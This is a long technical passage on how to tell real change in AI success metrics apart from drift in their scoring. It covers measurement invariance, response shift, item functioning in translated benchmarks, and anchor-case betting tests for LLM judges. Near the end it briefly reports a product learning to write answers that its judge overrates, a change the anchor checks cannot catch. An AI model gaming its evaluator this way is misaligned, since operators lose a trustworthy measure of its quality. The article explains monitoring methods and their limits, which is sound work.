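Researchers can't go back and ask last year's patients to rate their health by this year's standards, the way a statistician can reclassify an old death certificate. Psychologists and survey researchers often face this problem, so they developed ways to test the scores themselves for definitional drift. These tests require several indicators of one construct, such as separate scores for the accuracy, clarity and completeness of an AI system's answers. If the construct improves, all its indicators should rise in predictable proportions, so if only one rises, its scoring rule may have changed.

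### The factor model

The tests look for measurement invariance, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined in 1993 as

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

Here x is a score, η is the true level of the construct, g is the group or date, and F is the distribution of scores. Among cases with the same true level, scores must have the same distribution at every date. The average score can still change if true levels change.

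Most tests use a simple model of how a score arises:

x = ν + λη + ε

The intercept ν is the expected score of a case whose true level is zero. The loading λ is how much the score rises when the true level rises by one unit, and ε is random error. Analysts can't observe η directly, so they estimate the loadings from how strongly the indicators vary together.

Random errors cancel out in a large average. If the loading stays the same, then

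change in average score = change in ν + λ × real change

Comparing averages over time therefore requires equal intercepts. If a judge starts adding half a point to every clarity score, the average rises by 0.5 even though no answer has become clearer. The loading does not change, because clearer answers still score higher than unclear ones by the same margin.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance in stages, adding one restriction at a time. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) explains which comparisons each stage permits.

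| Level | What must be equal across dates | What an analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators measure the construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Average levels |

*Configural* invariance fails when people understand an indicator in completely different ways. *Assessing measurement invariance of familism and parental respect across race/ethnicity in adolescents* gives the example of "fussy", which means picky in British English but easily upset in American English.

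Leitgöb and colleagues note that most studies skip the strict level because comparing averages doesn't require it. But many success metrics count cases above a threshold, and those counts depend on the amount of error. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, so 2.3% of scores exceed it. If the judge becomes noisier and the standard deviation grows by a fifth, 4.8% of scores will exceed the threshold, even though the average hasn't changed.

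To test each level, analysts check whether the added restriction makes the model fit the data noticeably worse. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. As a rule of thumb, a restriction is acceptable if it lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01. A chi-square test can also compare the models, but in large samples it rejects restrictions that are only trivially wrong.

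*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applied these tests to survey answers that a language model generated for simulated men and women. The CFI was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 with equal loadings, 0.932 with equal intercepts and 0.931 with equal error variances. Requiring equal loadings lowers the CFI by only 0.001, but requiring equal intercepts lowers it by a further 0.021, about twice the 0.01 that the rule of thumb allows. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for scalar invariance is limited, yet counts its hypothesis of invariance as supported. By the usual standard, comparing the men's and women's averages would not be safe. The chi-square figures would also reject equal loadings (p is about 0.008), so the result depends on which test is used. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* notes that researchers have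 not agreed on the best index or cut-off.

An indicator can fail an invariance test even when its meaning hasn't changed. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that when a group's average is near one end of a scale, its members' scores have little room to vary, which weakens correlations and lowers loadings. The same could happen when an AI system improves until nearly every answer gets top marks. Welzel and colleagues prefer to check whether a measure correlates with other things as theory predicts. Their critics reply that such a check already assumes the scores are comparable. Either way, a success metric near its ceiling can't register much further improvement.

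Full invariance is rare in survey data, so many researchers settle for partial invariance, in which at least two indicators keep the same loadings and intercepts and the others may change. The comparison then relies on the stable indicators, so the analyst has to know which ones they are. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient and a later, detailed simulation that found it adequate under various conditions.

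### Three indicators and several possible explanations

Suppose a judge scores an AI system's answers for accuracy, clarity and completeness, with loadings of 1, 0.8 and 1.2. Between two months, the average accuracy and clarity scores stay the same, while the average completeness score rises by 0.8. The mean of the three scores rises by 0.27, and a dashboard would show an improvement in quality.

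A real improvement of 0.27 should have raised accuracy by 0.27, clarity by 0.21 and completeness by 0.32. Since two of the three didn't move, the obvious explanation is that quality stayed the same and the judge became more generous about completeness. But other explanations fit the averages equally well:

| Real rise in quality | Shift in accuracy intercept | Shift in clarity intercept | Shift in completeness intercept |
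|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.25 | +0.43 |
| 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.53 | 0 |

In the last row, quality rose by 0.67, which accounts for the whole rise in completeness because 1.2 × 0.67 ≈ 0.8. The judge also became stricter about accuracy and clarity by just enough to hide the improvement. Collecting more answers wouldn't show which row is correct, because all three predict the same scores.

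*DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* states the problem in general form. If we add a constant c to the real change and subtract c times each indicator's loading from its intercept, the predicted data stay the same. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for loadings, since a wider spread of true levels can look like larger loadings. The data show that the indicators moved relative to one another, but not which of them moved.

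An analyst can resolve the ambiguity only by assuming that some indicators are stable. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the statistical methods, gives an example in which that assumption is wrong. Relying on an item that had shifted raised one group's estimated level by 0.8 and made three stable items appear to have shifted in the opposite direction.

Automatic methods make assumptions too. The alignment method, which Leitgöb and colleagues describe, assumes that most indicators are stable and a few have changed. In the example, that assumption favours the first row, with no real change and one large shift. A Bayesian alternative assumes that every indicator may have changed slightly. Here that implies minimising the sum of the squared shifts, which gives the middle row. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that this approach can shrink a large shift and create false shifts in stable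 indicators. If only the completeness score had drifted, the middle row would show a false improvement of 0.31.

Records of what changed can be better evidence than either method. If somebody rewrote the completeness criterion that month and left the other two alone, the first row is much more plausible. If the operator replaced the whole judge, we have little reason to assume any intercept stayed the same.

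The test can also miss drift. Suppose a new judge scores the same work 0.5 higher on accuracy, 0.4 higher on clarity and 0.6 higher on completeness. These shifts are proportional to the loadings, so they look the same as a real improvement of 0.5, and the scores pass the test for equal intercepts. This is a serious weakness when one model scores every indicator, because a shift in its general leniency (the change of origin described earlier) may affect them all. Rescoring fixed cases would expose the shift.

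The factor model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real improvement as drift. If developers had taught the system to give fuller answers, completeness could really have improved while accuracy and clarity stayed the same. The model would still treat the rise as an intercept shift, because it assumes that one underlying quality drives all three scores. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) calls this a *reflective* model, in which the construct causes the indicators. In a *formative* model, the indicators make up the construct, as accuracy, clarity and completeness arguably make up quality. These indicators need not rise together, so the operator would have to check each one separately for drift.

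### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Workplace researchers met the same problem when they asked employees to rate themselves before and after training. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished three kinds of change. In *alpha* change, the true level changes and the scale stays constant. In *beta* change, people recalibrate the scale, so a 6 no longer stands for the same level. In *gamma* change, they redefine what they are rating.

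For example, a manager might rate her listening skills as 7 out of 10 before a course and 5 afterwards. She may have improved while also learning how much better a good listener can be. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* cites the warning that comparing the two ratings would then be an invalid way to judge the programme. Levari's students, who began to call purple dots blue, also seem to have recalibrated their scale.

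Health researchers study similar changes under the name *response shift*. A patient who has lived with severe pain may later describe the same pain as moderate, which is recalibration. If family life comes to matter more to her than physical strength, that is reprioritisation. If she stops thinking of health as the absence of symptoms and starts to think of it as independence, that is reconceptualisation. In 2005 the psychometrician Frans Oort connected these processes to the factor model:

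| What changed | Golembiewski's term | Response-shift term | What moves in the factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true level | Alpha change | True change | The average of η |
| The standard for a given score | Beta change | Recalibration | Intercepts, and sometimes error variances |
| The importance of an indicator | No separate term | Reprioritisation | Loadings |
| The meaning of the construct | Gamma change | Reconceptualisation | Which indicators measure it |

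Oort also split the change in an indicator's average into three parts, much as Kitagawa's method splits a change in a rate:

change in average = Δν + Δλ × α₁ + λ₀ × Δα

Here α is the average true level, Δ means "change in", and 0 and 1 mark the early and late dates. Suppose patients' average wellbeing falls from 3 to 2. On one question, recalibration raises the intercept from 1 to 2, and reprioritisation raises the loading from 1 to 1.2. The average answer rises from 4 to 4.4. Recalibration adds 1, reprioritisation adds 0.4 and the real decline subtracts 1, so a hospital that looked only at the average answer would see an improvement.

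The formula separates these parts only if the analyst has a stable indicator to set the scale. The split between recalibration and reprioritisation also depends on which level of wellbeing is set as zero, but the part due to real change does not.

*Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* notes that longitudinal studies often compare averages without first testing for invariance. It cites a 2016 finding that several widely used depression scales did not stay invariant between assessments, so a fall in a patient's total score may not reflect an equal fall in depression.

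### Yes-or-no items

Many AI metrics count yes-or-no verdicts, for which a straight-line model works poorly. Item response theory instead models the probability p of a "yes":

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the true level, b is the level at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a describes how sharply the item separates low levels from high ones. An item has *differential item functioning* if cases with the same θ have different chances of a "yes" in different groups or at different dates. The difference is called *uniform* if b changes, which makes "yes" more likely at every level or less likely at every level. It is called *non-uniform* if a changes, which makes the size of the difference depend on the level. As *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* explains, uniform differences correspond to unequal intercepts and non-uniform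 ones to unequal loadings.

Suppose a judge decides whether a post contains a threat, and a = 1. A post exactly at the boundary b has a 50% chance of a "yes". If b falls by one unit, the same post's chance rises to 73%.

Such shifts are common in translated AI benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated versions of two benchmarks with the English originals. On MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 48% of the tested items on average functioned differently than in English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the average was 32%. Across both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average. A model's average scores in two languages therefore reflect changes in the questions as well as differences in its ability.

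These effects are also harder to measure because they are so large. The study corrected its estimates using anchor items that it assumed were stable, but in Swahili it flagged 69% of the MMLU items. When most items seem to have shifted, the assumption that a typical item is stable is no longer very useful.

### Do benchmarks measure the same thing in different models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can assume invariance even between two language models. MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. If every question counts equally, a 10-point gain in law adds as many correct answers as a 58-point gain in chemistry. A developer could therefore raise the overall score by training a model on legal questions, and Sühr and colleagues call it absurd to describe that as an increase in general intelligence. The same argument applies to successive versions of one system if their training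 data differ.

They also tested whether a human personality questionnaire works for GPT-4. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means that open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variation.

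This is good evidence against reading GPT-4's answers as a human personality profile, but weaker evidence about differences between models, because all 100 runs came from one model with some randomness in its answers. Sühr and colleagues had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

Benchmarks can still be useful without invariance. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks often rank models consistently, even when researchers recreate the test questions, provided the models had the same training data. But the accuracy figures can change considerably on the recreated tests. Tracking one system's success over time depends on those figures, so a stable ranking of models is of little help.

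### Judges that are steady but insensitive

A judge can also be stable because it overlooks differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits that changed what a claim asserted, such as widening the population it covered or removing "may", and other edits that changed only its format, style or word order. Three annotators labelled each pair of sentences, and the researchers kept an edit only if at least two annotators agreed that it had the intended effect.

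The researchers had seven judges grade the claims, and set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The judges then kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits on average, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of those.

Judges noticed 38% of the changes that widened a claim, 26% of those that made it more confident, and only 21% of those that removed a hedge. If an AI system gradually stopped hedging, a metric based on these judges might barely move. In the factor model, such a judge has a small loading. If its loading and intercept stayed the same for years, the judge would pass a test for invariance over time while missing most of the real change.

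The low figure depends partly on the design. The edits were deliberately small, and a judge could lower its grade in response to one without crossing the cut-off. The judges may therefore be more sensitive when the changes are larger or when a system uses the full range of grades.

It is better to report a judge's scores on harmless and meaningful edits separately than to combine them, because a low combined score wouldn't show which fault the judge has. A judge that never changes its verdict would score 100% on harmless edits and 0% on meaningful ones, and a judge that changes it after every edit would do the reverse. Averaging the two scores gives both judges 50%. Taking the lower score instead would give both zero, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one.

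A judge can agree with human labels and still have this problem. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the labels in well-known test sets from surface features such as length and punctuation. When choosing between two answers, the programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of a judge's agreement could therefore come from these features rather than from assessing the content.

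### When a reliability figure describes the cases

Older statistics from classical test theory can mislead in another way. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the people or answers being tested. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026) examined whether KR-20 also measures a judge's reliability. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict for every item.

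On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. By this measure, a perfect judge would have seemed no more reliable than this one, which got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality. The close match on the real answers was partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised its KR-20.

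If an AI system improves until its answers are all similarly good, KR-20 will tend to fall even if the judge applies the same rule. An operator could mistake this real improvement for a deteriorating judge and raise a false alarm about drift.

Zhu raises a similar objection to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. That paper varies the prompt, which provides information about the judge, but it also treats reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Reliability here is the share of variation that comes from true differences in quality. Suppose 70% of the variation is real and 30% is error. If the real variation halves and the error stays the same, reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.54, and a judge that had just met the standard would fail it.

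Zhu recommends calculating any reliability figure on the correct verdicts as well as on the judge's, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an item. In this test the judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, a leniency that KR-20 had not revealed.

Comparing several judges on the same cases also provides information about each one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives each judge its own loading and intercept in a model of which of two answers is better. But the model defines the true preference as whatever the judges share, so it can't detect a bias common to all of them. *LLM Judges as Raters* instead sets the severity of human markers at zero and measures every AI judge relative to them, so its severity estimates depend on the human markers' standard.

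### What a single score loses

A system that reports only one score can't run any of these tests. The change in its average gives one equation with two unknowns, the intercept shift and the real change. In the three-indicator example, a change of +0.27 is consistent with no improvement, an improvement of 0.67 or anything in between. Two indicators with known loadings allow one check on whether they moved in proportion, and three allow two. But testing whether one construct explains how the indicators vary together requires at least four if the data come from a single date.

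Adding indicators helps only if they measure the same construct, and a shared label doesn't guarantee that. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. An average of several "bias" scores could therefore improve because the models got better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues note that a weak correlation can also mean that two benchmarks define a broad concept in different but valid ways.

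Keeping the answers to individual items can reveal still more. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Models with similar accuracy often succeeded on different items, and items that behaved alike often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Part of a model's score can therefore come from favouring one answer. GPT-4's apparent collapse on prime numbers had a similar cause, which researchers discovered only when they also tested composite numbers.

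## Fixed anchor cases and alarms for a system in operation

An operator who plans to replace a judge can test the new one first, for example with the 200-call audit in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. But many judges run on another company's servers, and that company can change the model without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of monitoring. They asked four of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. An operator who relies on a hosted judge therefore needs a check that runs alongside the system and can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product.

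### Cases that only the judge can move

Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* proposes a check that uses anchors, which are cases that people have already scored. The operator sets them aside before monitoring starts and never alters the cases or their scores. While the system runs, the judge regularly rescores an anchor picked at random, for example after every ten live cases. If the product gets worse, the live scores fall but the anchor scores don't, because the anchors contain only old outputs. If the anchor scores shift, the judge must have changed. The check also detects edits to the judge's prompt, provided the anchors pass through the same software as live cases.

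Li puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns each anchor reading into a gap:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

Adding 1 and halving keeps g between 0 and 1. The baseline is the average gap when monitoring began, and a reading's deviation is its gap minus the baseline. Because of the halving, if the judge starts scoring the same cases 0.10 higher, the average deviation is 0.05.

The human scores cancel out of the average deviation because the same scores appear in both the gap and the baseline. They still make the readings less noisy, since a judge's distance from a human score varies less than its raw score does. They also show whether a changed judge has moved closer to people's judgements or further away.

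### A test based on betting

Single readings vary, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when the deviations are too large to be chance. An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if it is run once. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who repeats the test on the latest readings each time a new one arrives has many chances of a false alarm and will probably get one sooner or later.

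Li uses a betting test instead. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become more generous. After each anchor reading,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × deviation)

The gambler has to choose the bet before seeing the reading and keep it small enough that wealth cannot fall below zero. If the judge has not changed, the deviations average zero, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. If the judge has become more generous, wealth tends to grow exponentially.

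The alarm sounds when wealth reaches a threshold, such as 40. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 40. To see why, suppose many gamblers play and each stops on reaching 40. If more than one in 40 of them got there, their wealth alone would lift the average above 1, which can't happen in a fair game. This limit, Ville's inequality, holds however long the test runs and however often the operator checks it.

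Suppose every deviation is exactly 0.05 and the bet is 1. Each reading then multiplies wealth by 1.05, and the number of readings needed to reach 40 is

ln 40 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 75.6

so the alarm sounds at the 76th reading. With one anchor for every ten live cases, that takes 760 cases. Random variation makes it slower. If the deviations alternate between +0.25 and −0.15, they still average 0.05, but each pair of readings multiplies wealth by 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.0625 instead of 1.05² = 1.1025. The alarm then takes about 120 readings, or 1,200 cases.

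A bigger bet earns more from a steady deviation but loses more to variation. Li sets the bet at roughly the average past deviation divided by the average squared deviation, which comes close to the fastest growth. In a long deployment, however, months of readings without a shift would bring the past average close to zero, and it would respond slowly to a new shift. Li's simulations had only 300 cases before each change, so they don't test this. Restarting the game at intervals would help, but every restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

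The judge in Li's main experiment scored five qualities, such as correctness and coherence, and each score could drift up or down, so ten gamblers are needed. Each has to reach a wealth of 100 instead of 40 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10%.

### The anchors have to win a race

The second and main alarm monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every live case, and a stronger judge rescores a random sample. The anchors check the stronger judge. This alarm uses a similar betting test to detect declines separately for each topic and each quality, because an overall average can hide a decline in a single topic.

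If the stronger judge becomes harsher, the main alarm may sound without any fault in the product, so the anchors have to reveal the change in the judge before the operator acts on that alarm. Li therefore adds a waiting period, called a guard window, of W cases:

- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, or no more than W cases after it, the verdict is "judge". The same applies if only the anchor alarm sounds.
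- If the main alarm sounds and the anchors stay quiet for the next W cases, the verdict is "system".

A change in the judge is wrongly attributed to the product only if the anchor alarm comes more than W cases after the main alarm. This is likely when there are too few anchors. In one set of simulations, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and set W to 50. With 50 anchors and one reading every 20 cases, the change was wrongly attributed to the product in 98 of 120 runs. With 200 anchors and a reading every five cases, the anchor alarm's typical delay fell from 420 cases to 120, and the error never occurred.

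Improving only the main alarm makes this mistake more common. When Li raised the share of live cases sent to the stronger judge from 10% to 30%, the main alarm reacted faster to a harsher judge, and wrong verdicts against the product rose from 7% to 33%. An operator who makes the main alarm more sensitive also needs more frequent anchor readings or a longer window.

A longer window requires no extra judge calls, and false verdicts against the judge stay within their limit because that limit holds over any period. But a longer window delays the response to a real fault. A service that handles thousands of cases an hour would fill a 300-case window in less than an hour, while a clinic with ten cases a day would take a month.

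### Results on answers and summaries

Li stored judges' scores for about 1,500 assistant answers that people had already rated, then used them to simulate streams of 1,200 cases in which something changed after the first 300. The tests included two real changes to the judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. Li then repeated the tests on summaries of Reddit posts without adjusting any settings. The table gives the results with 200 anchors, a reading every five cases and a window of 300.

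| What changed | Verdict counted as correct | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Product got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge version | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt and worse product | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The last two rows test which alarm goes off first, because a harsher judge can also set off the main alarm. Across both rows, 110 of 120 verdicts were correct for answers and all 120 were correct for summaries. (The paper's abstract gives 240 out of 240 for summaries, but its table covers 120 runs.) The stricter prompt lowered summary scores more than answer scores, so the anchors detected it sooner for summaries, typically after 205 cases instead of 370.

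The perfect result for the new judge version is less impressive than it looks. That version was slightly more generous overall, and the main alarm reacts only to falls, so the change was never likely to be mistaken for a worse product, as Li acknowledges. Two of the 60 alarms also seem to have sounded before the judge changed, since a separate comparison excluding early alarms gives a detection rate of 97%. Detection was slow, typically taking about 500 cases, and it depended on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and a reading every 20 cases, the alarm caught the new version in only 4 of 60 runs.

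On the same anchor readings, the repeated significance test raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams of answers and 67% of the unchanged streams of summaries, compared with 3% for the betting test. Li calls the repeated significance test the industry default but cites no survey of companies. An older method, the Page–Hinkley test, adds up deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. After Li tuned that limit on extra streams with no drift, the test gave false alarms in 8% of the unchanged streams of answers. It also caught the new judge version in only 8% of runs, no more often than it raised false alarms, so it was useless for detecting that change.

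These percentages describe only two judge changes, because the 60 runs reuse the same stored scores. The stored scores also make the baseline exact. A live judge may score the same anchor differently each time, which could introduce an error into the baseline. That error would look like a small permanent deviation and could eventually set off the alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce it.

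The full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every live case, and the anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of that. At the prices Li used, this comes to about $1.20 for 1,200 cases. Waiting through the longer window raised the cost to about 70% when the judge's prompt changed. Another arrangement cost 21% but missed most declines in the product. These figures exclude the human labels. Scoring 200 anchors on five qualities takes 1,000 human ratings, which would probably cost far more than the judge calls.

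### Changes the anchors can miss or misread

Li warns that anchor labels go stale when people's idea of quality changes. The human scores cancel out of the average, so stale labels don't affect the alarm, but they can mislead whoever investigates it. Suppose a company decides that short answers are better and rewrites its judge prompt accordingly. The alarm would correctly show that the judge had changed, but the old labels would make the new judge look worse. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The operator should then calculate a new baseline and remember that human raters' standards can drift too.

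The average anchor score can also stay the same while the judge changes. For example, Gemma 4's opposite shifts on weak and strong research proposals could cancel out on a balanced set of anchors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests comparing how the old and current judges rank the same anchors, which would reveal such a change. Changes that affect only one topic are also hard to detect, because Li's test pools all the anchors. If a tenth of the anchors concern computer code and the judge starts scoring only those 0.2 lower, the average falls by 0.02.

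Anchors show how the judge scores old cases, which may not resemble current ones. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a product raises the true pass rate by two points, to 65%, but the judge is three points less likely to pass a good output from the new version. The measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points. The figures imply that the judge's ordinary errors shrink the gain to 1.7 points, and that missing another 3% of the good outputs then subtracts 1.95 points. Anchors from the old version would correctly show no change, because the judge still scores them the same way. The metric moves in the wrong direction even though its definition hasn't drifted. Adding anchors from each new version would help, as long as people label them and the operator keeps the old ones for continuity.

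The verdict is also incomplete when the judge and the product change together. In the last row of the table, "judge" counts as correct even though the product had also got worse. Li chose this rule because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. An operator who took the verdict to mean that the product was fine would miss a real decline. If the old judge is still available, rescoring recent outputs with it would show whether the product had got worse. Otherwise people have to check a sample.

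The method also assumes that the judge scores anchors the same way it scores other cases. If a service handles 10,000 cases a day and scores one of its 200 anchors for every five cases, each anchor comes up about ten times a day. A host that caches responses to repeated requests could then keep returning the old scores after changing the model. Public anchor cases might also have been in the judge's training data, and a prompt tuned on the anchors could stay accurate on them while getting worse on other cases. Keeping the anchors private, giving them the same format as live cases, and not using them for tuning avoids most of these problems.

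Finally, the anchors don't detect when a product learns to write answers that the judge overrates, as Zhou's model did. The live scores rise while the anchor scores stay the same, so neither alarm goes off. *EPC* (2026) notes that even a well-calibrated judge can shape an agent that adapts to its feedback.

### Fresh human labels

Some companies have people label current cases instead. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitors the LLM judges that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and Netflix treats the majority label as correct. An alert goes out if a judge's accuracy falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. Netflix also runs this test separately on newly added titles, where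 unfamiliar cases appear first.

The limit adjusts to the difficulty of the sample. If three raters match the majority on 90%, 92% and 94% of texts, the judge has to reach 88%. If they match it on 80%, 92% and 98%, the limit drops to about 72%. This avoids penalising the judge for cases that people also find hard. However, a standard deviation based on three raters is very unstable, and one careless rater could lower the limit enough to hide a serious decline in the judge. The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the retuning that an alert should trigger has never run in live use.

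Fresh labels show whether the judge agrees with people today, while frozen anchors show whether it scores as it did before. At Netflix, the raters and the judges follow the same written guidelines, which experts sometimes revise. After a revision, both could change how they score and still agree with each other, while the share of texts that pass changes only because the definition did. A shift in the anchors' scores would reveal that change.

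*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that uses both kinds of check. People audit live conversations and keep renewing one set of reference cases, while a separate set stays fixed for testing new releases of the judge. The audits were needed because a panel of judges that had been in use for over a year did no better than chance on failures caused by the AI agent's own limitations, although the metrics for each component had looked acceptable. The panel scored −0.022 on a measure that takes the share of real failures a judge catches and subtracts the share of sound conversations it wrongly flags.

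By the final audit, the score had reached 0.55. At that level, a real change of ten points in the failure rate appears as a change of 5.5 points, provided the judge's error rates hold steady. Those rates changed during the improvement, so failure rates from before and after it are not comparable. The human labels also needed monitoring. Luo and Gao report that experts revised some of the reference labels, and that the reviewers' labels eventually agreed completely with the audit. They treat the reviewers' accuracy after that point as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

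*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets software rewrite the judge's prompt when the judge's recent errors pass a limit. The paper uses "judge drift" for any loss of agreement with people, even if the judge is unchanged and only the cases are new. In its experiments with customer-service conversations, rewriting could restore agreement, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. The software also had human ratings for every conversation turn, which few operators would have.

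The repair creates a problem for a success metric, because each rewrite can change how the judge scores the same case. The usual schedule in these experiments allowed up to six rewrites in 500 conversation turns, so a chart of the average score could contain six breaks. An operator could measure each break by rescoring a set of anchor cases after every rewrite.

### Watching the model directly

Testing whether the hosted model has changed at all is much cheaper. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the model the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) with those from earlier requests. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the hosted models Chauvin and colleagues could reach reveal these probabilities, and a host could recognise the test requests or store its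 answers to them.

A later method needs only the model's output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change tends to break the tie, so the model starts to give the same token every time. They monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host's public log confirmed one of these changes, a switch to an entirely different model.

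Both methods can often detect a single step of further training, even though that step may not noticeably change a judge's scores, and neither can detect an edit to the operator's own judge prompt. They are therefore most useful as a trigger. When one detects a change, the operator can immediately rescore all the anchors instead of waiting for hundreds of live cases. At Li's prices, rescoring 200 anchors would cost about 31 cents.

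### Alarms on live data

Betting tests can also monitor live results directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses one to warn when a deployed model's error rate is about to exceed an acceptable level. But the guarantee against false alarms holds only if the bets are fair when nothing has changed, and they may not be fair on live data.

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested this on software that corrects forecasts as new data arrive. Their betting test checks whether readings look as if they came in random order. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that really were in random order, but in all 135 runs on five real datasets, where its guarantee would allow about seven false alarms. Part of the problem was that the readings came from a forecaster that kept adjusting itself, so the alarm sounded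 in all 60 runs even when Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift.

Anchors largely avoid this problem because the operator draws them at random from a fixed set, and an unchanged judge should score them the same way from day to day. The main alarm lacks this protection because it relies on live cases, which may be harder on Mondays or during a product launch. Li's simulated streams draw on one fixed collection of cases, so they probably contain no such patterns. The main alarm gave almost no false alarms in those simulations, but it could give more in a real service.

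False alarms do the most damage when software acts on them automatically. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the forecaster adapt more aggressively. During one difficult stretch of weather data, the alarm sounded every five to ten steps, so the stronger response never wore off. At the worst moment, one model's error was about 12 times as large as it would have been without the alarm. The other two models' forecasts were so far off that the researchers' safety limit ended all six runs. Han and Qu tried two other detectors, which also sounded in every run. They conclude that such systems lack a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is wrong. For a system that acts on its own success metric, rescoring the anchors is one such response, because it takes little work and doesn't change the product.

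## How to change a definition without losing the trend

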